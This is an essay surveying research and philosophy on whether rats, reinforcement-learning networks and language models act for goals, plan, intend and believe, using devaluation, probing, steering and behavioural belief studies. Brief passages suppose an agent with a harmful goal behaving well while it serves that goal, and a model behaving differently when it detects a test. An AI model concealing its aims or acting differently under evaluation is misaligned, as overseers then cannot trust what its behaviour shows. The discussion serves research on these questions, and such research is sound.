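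According to *A Unified Theoretical Framework for Cognitive Sequencing*, moderately trained rats adjust easily when an outcome loses its value, but overtrained rats and people seem not to.

Damage to the striatum, a structure deep in the forebrain, can also change whether behavior is goal-directed or habitual. *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* reports that rats with damage to the outer part, the dorsolateral striatum, remain goal-directed even after long training. The inner part, the dorsomedial striatum, is necessary for goal-directed action. If only damage to the inner part had an effect, goal-directed control might just be more fragile than habitual control. But each kind of damage removes one form of control and spares the other, so the two probably depend on partly separate mechanisms.

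Other interventions support the distinction. In *The role of the anterior, mediodorsal, and parafascicular thalamus in instrumental conditioning*, researchers disconnected part of the prefrontal cortex from part of the thalamus in rats. These rats learned to press as well as the others, but devaluation affected them differently. In *Dorsomedial striatal neuroinflammation causes excessive goal-directed action control by disrupting astrocyte function*, inflaming the dorsomedial striatum prevented rats from forming habits under a reward schedule that normally produces them. But the treated rats also worked harder for food in a separate test, so the treatment changed their motivation too.

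"It pressed in order to get food" is therefore true of some rats and false of others that make the same movements. The description also predicts how the rat will respond after an experience that had nothing to do with the lever, which the movements alone do not predict. A neutral term such as "outcome-sensitive action" would still describe the action by its relation to the food. The test applies only to one action at one stage of training. The same rat might press the lever from habit but run through a maze in order to reach water.

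### Moving the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studied a small network that finds its way through mazes to a piece of cheese. The researchers identified 11 channels (grids of activations within the network) that seemed to track the cheese's position. They edited these activations to send the network to other squares.

They measured success by how likely the network was to take the path to the chosen square. This score averaged 0.647 over all the open squares in 13 × 13 mazes when they edited only channel 55, and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network must also have tracked the cheese in ways they had not found.

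The maze experiment differs from devaluation because it changes where the network goes, not the value of the cheese. In devaluation, researchers make a rat dislike a food after the rat has learned to press a lever for it. A network like this one receives rewards only during training, and once its weights are fixed, it may have no separate value for the cheese that researchers could change. The closest equivalent in rats would be convincing a rat that its food had moved.

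Redirecting a network also doesn't show that it plans. A moth that flies towards a lamp would fly elsewhere if someone could alter its signal for the lamp's position. The edited channels seem to specify a destination, which is one thing we might mean by a goal. A state that specifies the steps for getting there would be better evidence of planning.

### A plan in a Sokoban player

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to finish, so looking ahead helps. Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a network that plays Sokoban in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The network is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no separate component for predicting the results of its actions. It solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before moving, which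 suggests planning, but rules of thumb might produce the same benefit. Bush and colleagues therefore wanted evidence that the network forms plans, evaluates them by their consequences and acts on them.

They trained probes to read whether the player would step onto each square again and, if so, from which direction it would next arrive. They also trained probes to read whether the player would push a box off the square and, if so, in which direction the next box would go. Both concern the future, so the researchers could label the training data only after each game had ended. The probes used just the 32 activations at the square's position in the network, and they did far better than probes given only the board.

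But a probe can predict behaviour without detecting a plan. If the network always went clockwise around walls, a probe could predict its route from activity that encoded only where the walls were. The probe's predictions for the whole board are more informative, because they tended to form connected routes from boxes to targets. The network extended several of these routes at once, both forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some examples, a short route appeared first and a longer one replaced it when the short one would not work. These examples are qualitative. Bush and colleagues also made the network wait five steps before moving in 1,000 games. The predictions became more accurate during the wait, so the network was apparently still working on its plan.

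They then tested whether the decoded plans controlled the moves, using puzzles with a short route and a long one. The network normally takes the short route. They added the probe's direction for "never" at squares on the short route, and its direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long route. They counted an attempt as a success only if the network solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the interventions with directions from untrained probes.

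| Layer | Player's route, trained probe | Player's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between probes. Disrupting the short route may therefore sometimes be enough to send the player the long way round. The best evidence comes from the box's route in layer 3, where random directions almost never worked.

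The researchers specified only the start of the long route, and the network found the rest and still solved the puzzle. This intervention changed the network's route but not its goal, whereas the edits to the maze network changed the goal. A network that was only following a learned sequence of moves would more likely have got stuck when pushed off that sequence.

The two properties that the probes read describe moves, not the aim of getting every box onto a target. The network may represent that aim somewhere else, or the aim may exist only in how the network forms and revises plans. A network can therefore have an explicit plan without an explicit goal, and failing to find a "goal" feature in it would not show that its behaviour has no goal.

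### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that Claude sometimes plans a rhyme before it starts a line, rather than looking for one only at the end. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. The feature made "rabbit" more likely as the last word and influenced the words leading up to it. Replacing it with a feature for another word changed the ending, but only if the researchers did this at the end of the first line. The later edits from "rabbit" to "mouse" often failed, so a planned word does not fully determine the ending.

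A simpler case is the choice between "a" and "an". A model that is about to write "accountant" has to write "an" first, so it needs some information about the next word before it chooses the article. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* counts this as planning only if an internal state both causes the later word and shapes the earlier text to suit it. In tests of Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, this ability increased with size. The models that planned had a feature for "accountant" that made them write "an". When writing couplets, models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

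Maar et al. (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, draw the stronger conclusion that implicit planning is a universal mechanism. When they steered models towards a rhyme such as "-ight" at the end of the first line, both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed. They found implicit planning in models with as few as 1 billion parameters.

The two results may be compatible, because a steered model can do things that it rarely does without steering. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* also finds that models seldom plan far ahead in couplets, but that steering them towards a planned word produces some planning. If so, Maar and colleagues have shown that small models can write towards a given word, but not how often they choose one without steering. To claim that a model had the ending of a particular couplet in mind, one needs evidence about that couplet.

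### Is a planned word an intention?

The philosopher Iwan Williams compared such states with human intentions in the preprint *Intention-like representations in language models?*, which he discussed in an interview, AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Iwan Williams*. He considered Claude's features for planned words and the function vectors that Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) had described in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They found that a few attention heads carry a function vector, a compact representation of the task a model is doing. For example, a model that has seen pairs such as "rich, poor" and "young, old" represents the task of finding opposites. When researchers add the vector for this task while the model reads only the word "common", the model answers "rare".

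Williams assessed both kinds of state by five properties that philosophers associate with intentions, drawing heavily on Michael Bratman's work.

| Property | What it means for a person | Williams's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function | The intention makes the world fit it | Some evidence, with complications |
| Distant outcomes | She can intend to retire in 30 years | Fairly strong, over short distances |
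| Abstraction | She can intend to get a well-paid job without choosing one | Fairly strong |
| Commitment | She settles on one option and sticks to it | Weakest |
| Planning | Her intention shapes her other intentions | Fairly strong for rhymes |

The first property separates intentions from beliefs. In Williams's example, if the fridge is empty, someone who believes there is beer in it should give up the belief, but someone who intends to put beer there should go and get some. Chalmers similarly contrasts an AI system that believes lenders often refuse loans to a certain group with one that has such refusals as its goal.

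The features for planned words seem directive because they help produce the words they represent. But whether a state is directive could depend on when it is active. While the model is still reading a prompt, a vector for finding opposites might only describe the task.

On Shea's account, a function must be an effect that evolution or learning has preserved, so it also matters why the state exists. In the main stage of its training, a language model predicts the next word of existing texts and doesn't write any itself. The "rabbit" feature may have developed because it improved those predictions, and its influence on the model's own couplets could be a side effect. Williams suggests that models trained further on text they generate may have states with a directive function in this stronger sense. Whether a state has such a function matters little for predicting what the model will write next.

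According to Friedman and Duede's summary of Williams's evidence, both kinds of state can concern words at least ten tokens ahead. That is a long way in a couplet, but very short compared with a person's plan to retire. The evidence for planning comes mainly from the rhymes. A feature for "rhymes with 'it'" activates features for several suitable words, roughly as a person who intends to go on holiday then considers how to travel.

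It is hard to call any of these features a commitment because they are active together. At the end of the first line, Claude represents "habit" and "grab it" as well as "rabbit", and all of them influence what it writes. A person may want to visit both Denmark and Thailand in the same week, but once she intends to go to Denmark, she has ruled out Thailand. Williams imagines the model ending with "rabbit" in seven runs out of ten and with another word in the rest. He suspects that such architectures tend to make some outcomes more likely without settling on one.

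The variation between runs is weaker evidence than the parallel activity. A language model outputs a probability for each possible next word, and separate software usually picks one at random in proportion to these probabilities. If an engineer set that software to always pick the most probable word, the model would end the line the same way every time, but its inner states at the end of the first line would be unchanged. It would be odd if this setting alone gave the model an intention.

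Friedman and Duede object that people also keep alternatives in mind. Someone driving to a restaurant may choose a route that passes another one, in case the first is full. Her backup plan affects what she does now, but she still intends to eat at the first restaurant. So the fact that "habit" influences the second line doesn't show that the model has no commitment to "rabbit".

This is a fair objection to Williams's inference, but it doesn't provide the missing evidence of commitment. The driver switches only if she has a reason to, such as a full restaurant. A researcher could test the model for similar commitment by slightly weakening the "rabbit" feature after the model had planned its line. If the model was committed, it should still write towards "rabbit" unless the word no longer fitted. If the ending changed as soon as "habit" became slightly stronger, the features would be more like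 competing desires. Williams's summary, on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page, is that models have states that resemble intentions in many respects but differ from human ones in important ways.

### Three places to look for an agent's goal

A language model working as an agent may take hundreds of steps, which gives people more reason to ask what it is trying to do than when it writes a couplet. Suppose a user tells the agent to reach the exit of a grid. The prompt states a goal, but the agent may misunderstand or ignore it. The agent's activations may represent the exit as its destination. An observer who has seen neither the prompt nor the activations may also infer a goal from the agent's moves. The stated, represented and inferred goals are the same in a simple case, but they can differ.

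*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied an agent in a grid of this kind and explained why moves alone can be misleading. If the agent takes 14 steps when ten would do, it may be trying to reach the exit and navigating badly, or it may have another aim that requires a detour. An agent with a harmful goal might also behave well because that serves its goal for now. The researchers therefore combined behavioural tests with probes of the agent's activations.

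In the behavioural tests, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* compared the agent's moves with the best possible ones while varying the size of the grid, the number of obstacles and the arrangement of goals. The agent's performance depended on the difficulty of the grid, and it changed little when the grid was altered without becoming harder or easier. We would expect this of an agent with limited skill that was trying to reach the exit. An agent that had memorised particular routes should have done worse when a familiar grid changed, even if the new one was no harder.

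Activations can mislead as well, because a model can represent a goal without acting on it. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) examined how models respond to what a user wants to achieve by sending a message. For example, someone who asks at midnight whether it is normal to still be at work may want sympathy rather than a table of average working hours. Probes could read the user's intent from the models' activations several layers before it affected the output, yet the models' default answers often ignored it. Steering the models with a closely related direction made them act on it. Some models already acted on the tested intent without steering.

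That goal also belongs to the user. As with conflict, a model can represent a goal without having it. To show that a goal is the agent's own, a researcher has to find that changing the representation changes the actions the agent takes to reach the goal. In the grid, she might edit the represented position of the exit and put a wall across the usual route to the new position. If the agent went round the wall, the edited state would be working as a goal, but if the agent walked into it, the edit might have changed only a tendency to move in one direction.

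### When "in order to" predicts better

An action can result from training and still be done in order to reach a goal. The rat with the lever presses because of its training, which explains how the action came about, but some rats still press in order to get food. "In order to" here describes what the action depends on now. A critic may therefore be right that the agent heads for the exit because training rewarded it for doing so, but that doesn't rule out describing the agent as having a goal.

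The two explanations usually predict the same behaviour in familiar situations. Suppose the cheese was in the top right corner of every maze a network trained on. The network may have learned to go to the cheese or to go to the top right, and both possibilities fit every reward it received. They predict different behaviour when the cheese is at the bottom left, and the training record can't establish which prediction is correct. "Training rewarded it for reaching the cheese" predicts what the network will do in the new maze only if we assume that it learned to treat the cheese as its goal. A list of the moves that training rewarded would avoid this assumption, but it wouldn't predict what the network will do in a maze that isn't on the list.

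An explanation that uses "in order to" therefore predicts behavior better when the available means or the value of the outcome has changed and the system adjusts. The Sokoban player adjusted to a change in the available means when it finished the puzzle by a route it would normally avoid. A lightly trained rat adjusts to a change in the outcome's value when it stops pressing for food that makes it ill. An overtrained rat keeps pressing, so "it has a habit" is a better explanation than "in order to get food", which predicts that the rat will stop.

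Researchers could test a language-model agent for the second condition more directly than they could test the maze network, because a model can learn from its prompt that an outcome has lost its value. Suppose a programming agent keeps changing its code until a set of automatic tests passes. A researcher could put a note in the project's files that the tests are out of date and that nobody will look at the results. The note would reduce the value of the outcome, as the illness did for the rat, without mentioning the action. She would also need to hide the test results so that the agent could not learn from them. If the agent then stopped working on those tests, she could say that it had been changing the code to achieve something that passing them used to bring. If it read the note, could report its contents and went on as before, she would have reason to call its behaviour a habit.

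## Explaining from behaviour instead of from inner activity

The devaluation test requires no recording from the rat's brain. Adams changed how much the rat valued the food, then used its lever pressing to determine whether it pressed in order to get food. Interpretationists hold that applying a mental word never requires more than behavioural evidence of this kind. On their view, a system believes something if attributing the belief predicts what the system does, regardless of its internal activity.

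### Patterns that shorten a description

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, answered the objection that a belief of this sort exists only for the person making the predictions. He printed frames of 900 dots, in which runs of ten black dots alternated with runs of ten white ones to form five black bars, and let random noise spoil some of the dots. One can describe a frame by listing the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits, or by giving the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions. Dennett counted a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

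Suppose the rule takes 50 bits and the sender uses the most efficient code for the exceptions.

| Dots that break the rule | Bits for the exceptions | Total bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 123 |
| 10% | 422 | 472 |
| 25% | 730 | 780 |
| 50% | 900 | 950 |

Even with a quarter of the dots wrong, the rule saves 120 bits. With half of them wrong, stating the rule makes the message 50 bits longer. An observer who doesn't need an exact copy can leave out the exceptions and say "bars, with 25% noise", which is much shorter but will sometimes mislead her about a particular dot. Dennett thought people describe one another's beliefs this way, accepting some errors in exchange for a description they can use.

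His larger example was the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. Each square of a grid is on or off. If exactly two of its eight neighbours are on, the square stays as it is at the next step. If exactly three are on, it will be on, and otherwise it will be off. That rule predicts every square perfectly. Some groups of squares drift across the grid, returning to their original shape every few steps. In principle, one could build a computer from such groups and program it to play chess. Someone who knew this could predict the grid's future by looking for a good chess move, instead of calculating trillions of squares over hundreds of thousands of steps. She would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or a stray group might drift in and break the computer. Although nothing in this world is hidden, an observer who knew only the rule and the squares would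 have no practical way to predict the next move.

Dennett also held that such patterns have effects. A sign reading "Free Lunch" draws more people into a restaurant in New York than in Tokyo, and its lettering matters less than whether passers-by can understand it. This is the kind of difference-making that List and Menzies look for, and one can find it without examining anyone's brain.

Fodor expected to find a cleaner version of the pattern in the brain, just as the noisy frames came from a program that first drew perfect bars. Dennett replied by making frames differently. He scattered black dots around five centres, then repeatedly picked three dots in a column and gave all three the colour of the majority. This produced bars with fairly sharp edges, although no step drew a bar. Orderly beliefs might similarly result from many small processes that don't resemble beliefs. He conceded to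 Churchland that neuroscience will predict some of what everyday psychology treats as noise, but he doubted that people would give up a short description for one nearly as long as the full record.

A difficulty for this view is that two conflicting patterns can be equally real. Dennett imagined Brown and Jones, who both predict a woman, Ella, well over many years but attribute somewhat different beliefs to her and make different mistakes. They may disagree about whether she will take her own life. If she does, Jones, who predicted she wouldn't, can attribute his error to noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett held that there might be no further fact about which beliefs were really hers. That is hard to accept about something so serious, and it shows how much weaker his realism is than Fodor's.

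Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how realist Dennett's account is, and proposes a stricter test. A physical system has a pattern only if a short program can translate the system's states into that pattern. This should exclude Putnam's rock, because its translation is just a list of the rock's states, made up afterwards.

### Belief as the best prediction

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* quotes Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's (2025) version of the interpretationist account of belief. On this account, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions sufficiently well. The account covers beliefs and desires together because a single action fits many combinations of the two. A woman who takes an umbrella may believe it will rain and want to stay dry, or believe it will be sunny and want shade. To find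 out which, an observer has to see what she does when the forecast changes, or when someone offers her a sun hat.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that, under interpretationism, having a belief requires only patterns in the system's behaviour as a whole, not a particular inner counterpart of the belief. Smith and colleagues use a similar definition in their work on deception and note that an agent might meet it even if researchers could not easily find an inner representation of the belief.

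*AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes two refinements. William Child distinguished a constitutive version, which says that having a belief consists in being interpretable in this way, from a version that says only that the two always go together. The other refinement deals with systems that are too easy to interpret. Interpretationists such as Dennett exclude the thermostat by requiring the mental description to explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does.

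*AI Wellbeing* concludes that language agents, systems that use a language model to choose actions, have beliefs and desires under all viable interpretationist theories. Goldstein and Levinstein were less sure about language models themselves, because they found the evidence of stable dispositions to act inconclusive. How much behaviour is enough to attribute beliefs and desires is therefore both an empirical and a philosophical question.

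### Studying behaviour first

Some scientists put behaviour first for a different reason. They don't think anyone can interpret recordings without it. John Krakauer and colleagues made this case in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), as Friedman and Duede report. Marr had used feathers and flight to make a similar point, and Krakauer and colleagues sharpened it by choosing an ostrich feather, because nobody who studied that feather alone would discover flight.

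Their example of weakly electric fish is more useful because it describes an actual discovery. These fish produce an electric field and sense distortions in it to find objects in the dark. When two of them meet, each changes its signal so that they don't jam each other. Scientists worked out this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They realised only after watching fish catch prey that such signals mainly serve communication, whereas prey affects a small part of the field. They then applied signals to small areas of the fish and found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

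The recordings were accurate, but the experimenters had tested the nervous system with only one of the kinds of signal it handles. The example supports studying behaviour early, but not studying only behaviour, since finding the filter required an experiment on the fish's sensory processing.

Friedman and Duede apply the lesson to language models and go further. They think that scientists can answer many pressing questions, such as when to trust a model, while largely setting aside whether it has mental states. They treat a model as a participant in conversations, so its behaviour consists of what it writes and which tools it uses. Researchers can vary its circumstances in four ways:

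- its training and its standing instructions
- the type and wording of the prompt
- the tools available to it
- how much of the earlier conversation it can still read, and what that contains

With only five settings of each, there are 625 combinations to test, not counting repeats to allow for chance. Friedman and Duede also want severe tests, an idea from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A test is severe if a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail it. Asking a model whether it cares about plastic waste is not a severe test, because a model that didn't care could easily answer yes. A test that gives the model a slight reason to choose the wasteful option, without mentioning waste, comes closer.

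Friedman and Duede cite a study in which Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models whether governments should ban single-use plastics, then had them choose between disposable and reusable cutlery. Next, the models argued about the question with another model or read about it. When the researchers repeated the test, both the models' stated views and their choices had shifted. Friedman and Duede point out that one can report this result without attributing any beliefs to the models.

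That is true, but such a report doesn't connect the two shifts. Attributing a change of belief to the model would explain both and let us predict its answer to a third question. Friedman and Duede accept that their method doesn't guarantee that behaviour in one context will continue in another, and they regard this caution as a virtue. For an interpretationist, though, predicting behaviour in new contexts is the main reason to use the word "belief".

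### One number behind sixteen answers

Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder tested whether the word can do this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026). They gave models cases in which something was unknown, asked about each case in 16 ways, and checked whether a single number could predict the answers. This number, z, lies between 0 and 1, and they interpret it as the model's degree of belief.

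In one of the three subject areas, the model reads a patient's profile without being told whether he has chronic kidney disease. In three prompts, it has to estimate how likely this is, as a number, as one of five ranges, or on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". In the other 13, it has to make a decision. One of these is simply whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 describe the same choice in three ways, each at four levels. At one level, for example, the model is told to screen if the probability is at least 20%, offered a bet that wins four points if he has the disease and loses one if he doesn't, or told to treat a missed case as four times as bad as a needless screening. Anyone who only wanted the best average result would start saying yes at 20% in all three.

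For each decision, Smolin and Wilder used the formula

logit P(a = 1) = α + β logit(z)

Here a = 1 means that the model answers yes, and the logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The ratio α/β determines the value of z at which the model is equally likely to answer yes or no. β, which must be positive, determines how sharply its answers change around that value. Suppose α is 2.77 and β is 2 for the 20% bet, and z is one third for one patient. The logit of one third is −0.69, so the right side is 2.77 − 1.39, or about 1.39. That means odds of four to one, or an 80% chance that the model takes the bet. The table compares this model with one that has a β of 6 and the same α/β.

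| Degree of belief, z | Chance of yes, β = 2 | Chance of yes, β = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 16% | 1% |
| 0.20 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.33 | 80% | 98% |

The formula's simplicity matters because a complicated enough formula could encode almost any behaviour in one number. In this one, a higher degree of belief only makes a model more likely to answer yes.

Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases in each subject area. Besides the patients, they used games of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and social-science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. They fitted the formula on some cases and tested it on others, first inferring z from the three probability answers to predict the 13 decisions, then inferring z from the decisions to predict the probability answers.

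They scored the predictions mainly by concordance. When a model chose to screen one patient but not another, the prediction was right if it gave the first patient the higher chance of screening. Guessing scores 0.5. Predictions for highly capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95 and accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation in the models' answers. Letting the formula use two hidden numbers, or more flexible curves, made almost no difference. For the best models, the answer to "how probable is it?" alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the answers combined.

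Weaker models scored much lower. They were somewhat more likely to say yes as z rose, but the relation was weak and noisy. Their answers also depended on wording. For instance, they often accepted a bet only at a higher probability than they required to follow an equivalent rule, though caution about betting would have the same effect. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even less capable models can usefully be described as having degrees of belief that don't work quite like probabilities, but they also conclude that it is not necessarily productive to view early models as having beliefs.

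The strictest tests asked for predictions about kinds of prompt or subject that the formula had never been fitted to. Smolin and Wilder gave all the decisions the same α and β and added the threshold in the instructions, τ:

logit P(a = 1) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)]

If α is 0, β is 2, z is 0.2 and τ is 0.1, the chance of yes is about 84%, whether the prompt describes a rule, a bet or a cost. They fitted this version on two of the three descriptions and tested it on the third, did the same with three subject areas, and then held out a description and a subject area together. The predictions stayed highly accurate for the most capable models, with scores close to 1 on a measure like concordance, but were considerably less accurate for weaker models.

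This is good evidence for a limited claim. The way a model turns a probability into a choice carries over from the kidney tests to Werewolf, but z has to be inferred again for each case. The prompts also supply the payoffs, so the study provides little evidence about what a model wants. And a hospital's risk calculator with an adjustable cut-off would pass the kidney tests perfectly. An interpretationist can reply that the calculator's design already lets us predict its answers, and that it can't play Werewolf. That reply relies on the range of things the models can do, and Smolin and Wilder want to extend the method beyond single decisions.

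### A machine that looks up every answer

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass any conversational test of intelligence lasting up to an hour. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation of up to that length. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way and prints the next line. It converses as well as a person, but Block thought it no more intelligent than a toaster, because the programmers did all the thinking when they wrote the conversations.

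One reply is that nobody could build it. If a person can choose among 1,000 sensible remarks at each turn, 27 turns allow 10 to the power of 81 possible sequences, more than the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good reply for someone who treats behaviour as evidence of belief. No real system can store that much, so one that answers well over a wide range must use a method that needs less storage. It could still have memorised the answers to common questions, which is a reason to test models with unfamiliar ones.

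The reply doesn't help a constitutive interpretationist, who makes a claim about what belief is. If behaviour were enough for belief, it would be enough in an imaginary machine too. Dennett's standard of a shorter description doesn't exclude the machine either. Its table lists conversations the way the dot-by-dot list records an image, and "it believes that the keys are in the refrigerator" is far shorter. Requiring the mental description to do better than its rivals doesn't help, since the only way to predict the machine from its design is to look up the answer in an enormous table.

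The constitutive interpretationist can accept that the machine has beliefs, though few people will find that plausible. She can also say that the programmers' beliefs explain the conversation better than the machine's do, as a novelist's beliefs explain a character's lines. But then whether a system has beliefs depends on how it was made as well as on its behaviour. Block's machine is therefore a counterexample to the constitutive version, but only a weak objection to using behaviour as evidence of belief.

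### Accepting the predictions and denying the belief

Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that language models believe anything. *Fictionalism about Personas* takes a position of this kind. It agrees that everyday psychology predicts language models effectively, but it treats the personas they present to users as fictional characters that the models generate. A reader can likewise predict what Sherlock Holmes will do next from his beliefs, even though Holmes doesn't exist. The paper argues that realists can't explain how training would give a model the mental states of its persona.

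If the sceptic says that consciousness is missing, an interpretationist can reply with a counterexample from *AI Wellbeing*. Suppose an advanced alien species contacted us. We could plausibly know that they had beliefs and desires while still unsure whether their cognitive apparatus could produce conscious experience. Someone who disagrees would have to hold off saying that the aliens believed anything, even while negotiating with them.

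The argument that a persona is only a character, like Holmes, weakens once a model acts, because Holmes acts only within his stories. When a persona books a flight with a real credit card, something outside the story has chosen the flight, and attributing beliefs to it may be the best way to predict the next booking. A fictionalist could reply that the model makes the booking and the character only appears to want it. That reply brings back the question of whether the network or the character holds the belief, but it doesn't show that nothing holds one.

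The sceptic has a stronger case if beliefs must have the right internal causes. The predictions could succeed even if no single state caused the answers. Then, according to the sceptic, z would be a summary of 16 separate habits. Constitutive interpretationists would call this summary a belief, and representationalists would not. More behavioural data of the same kind would not persuade either side, but they can agree on how to find out whether there is a single state.

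### What each kind of evidence can settle

In Smolin and Wilder's study, every prompt about a patient repeated his profile. A model might have formed one estimate of his risk and used it to answer all 16 prompts. Or it might have used his age and blood pressure to work out each answer separately, and the answers would have agreed because they depended on the same facts. Behaviour can make the second possibility less likely, for example when the answers agree on unusual cases, but it can't rule it out.

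An intervention could distinguish Block's machine from a system with one state behind both answers. If someone changed the entry in which Block's machine answers that the keys are in the refrigerator, it would still tell a person who wanted to drive somewhere to look in the refrigerator first. In the other system, changing the shared state should change both answers. Inner evidence can also show which of two beliefs led to an action when either would have been enough, as in the case of Inspector Clouseau. It can also help when a model behaves differently because it has detected a test, a possibility that Friedman and Duede acknowledge.

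A probe can find a direction that separates true statements from false ones, but only the model's behaviour in varied situations can show whether that direction works like a belief or like something the model accepts for the moment. Researchers also learn from behaviour what to look for, as they did with the electric fish. Smolin and Wilder make this argument for their own method, which precisely specifies the behaviour whose mechanism a researcher would want to find.

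A researcher could therefore look for a direction in a model's activations that tracks z and steer along it while the model reads a patient's profile. Suppose this raised the model's stated probability from 10% to 33%. With the table's values for β = 2, its chance of accepting the bet should rise from 16% to 80%, and its decisions under the equivalent rule and costs should change by similar amounts. If only the stated probability changed, the direction would control what the model reports but not what it relies on when it decides.
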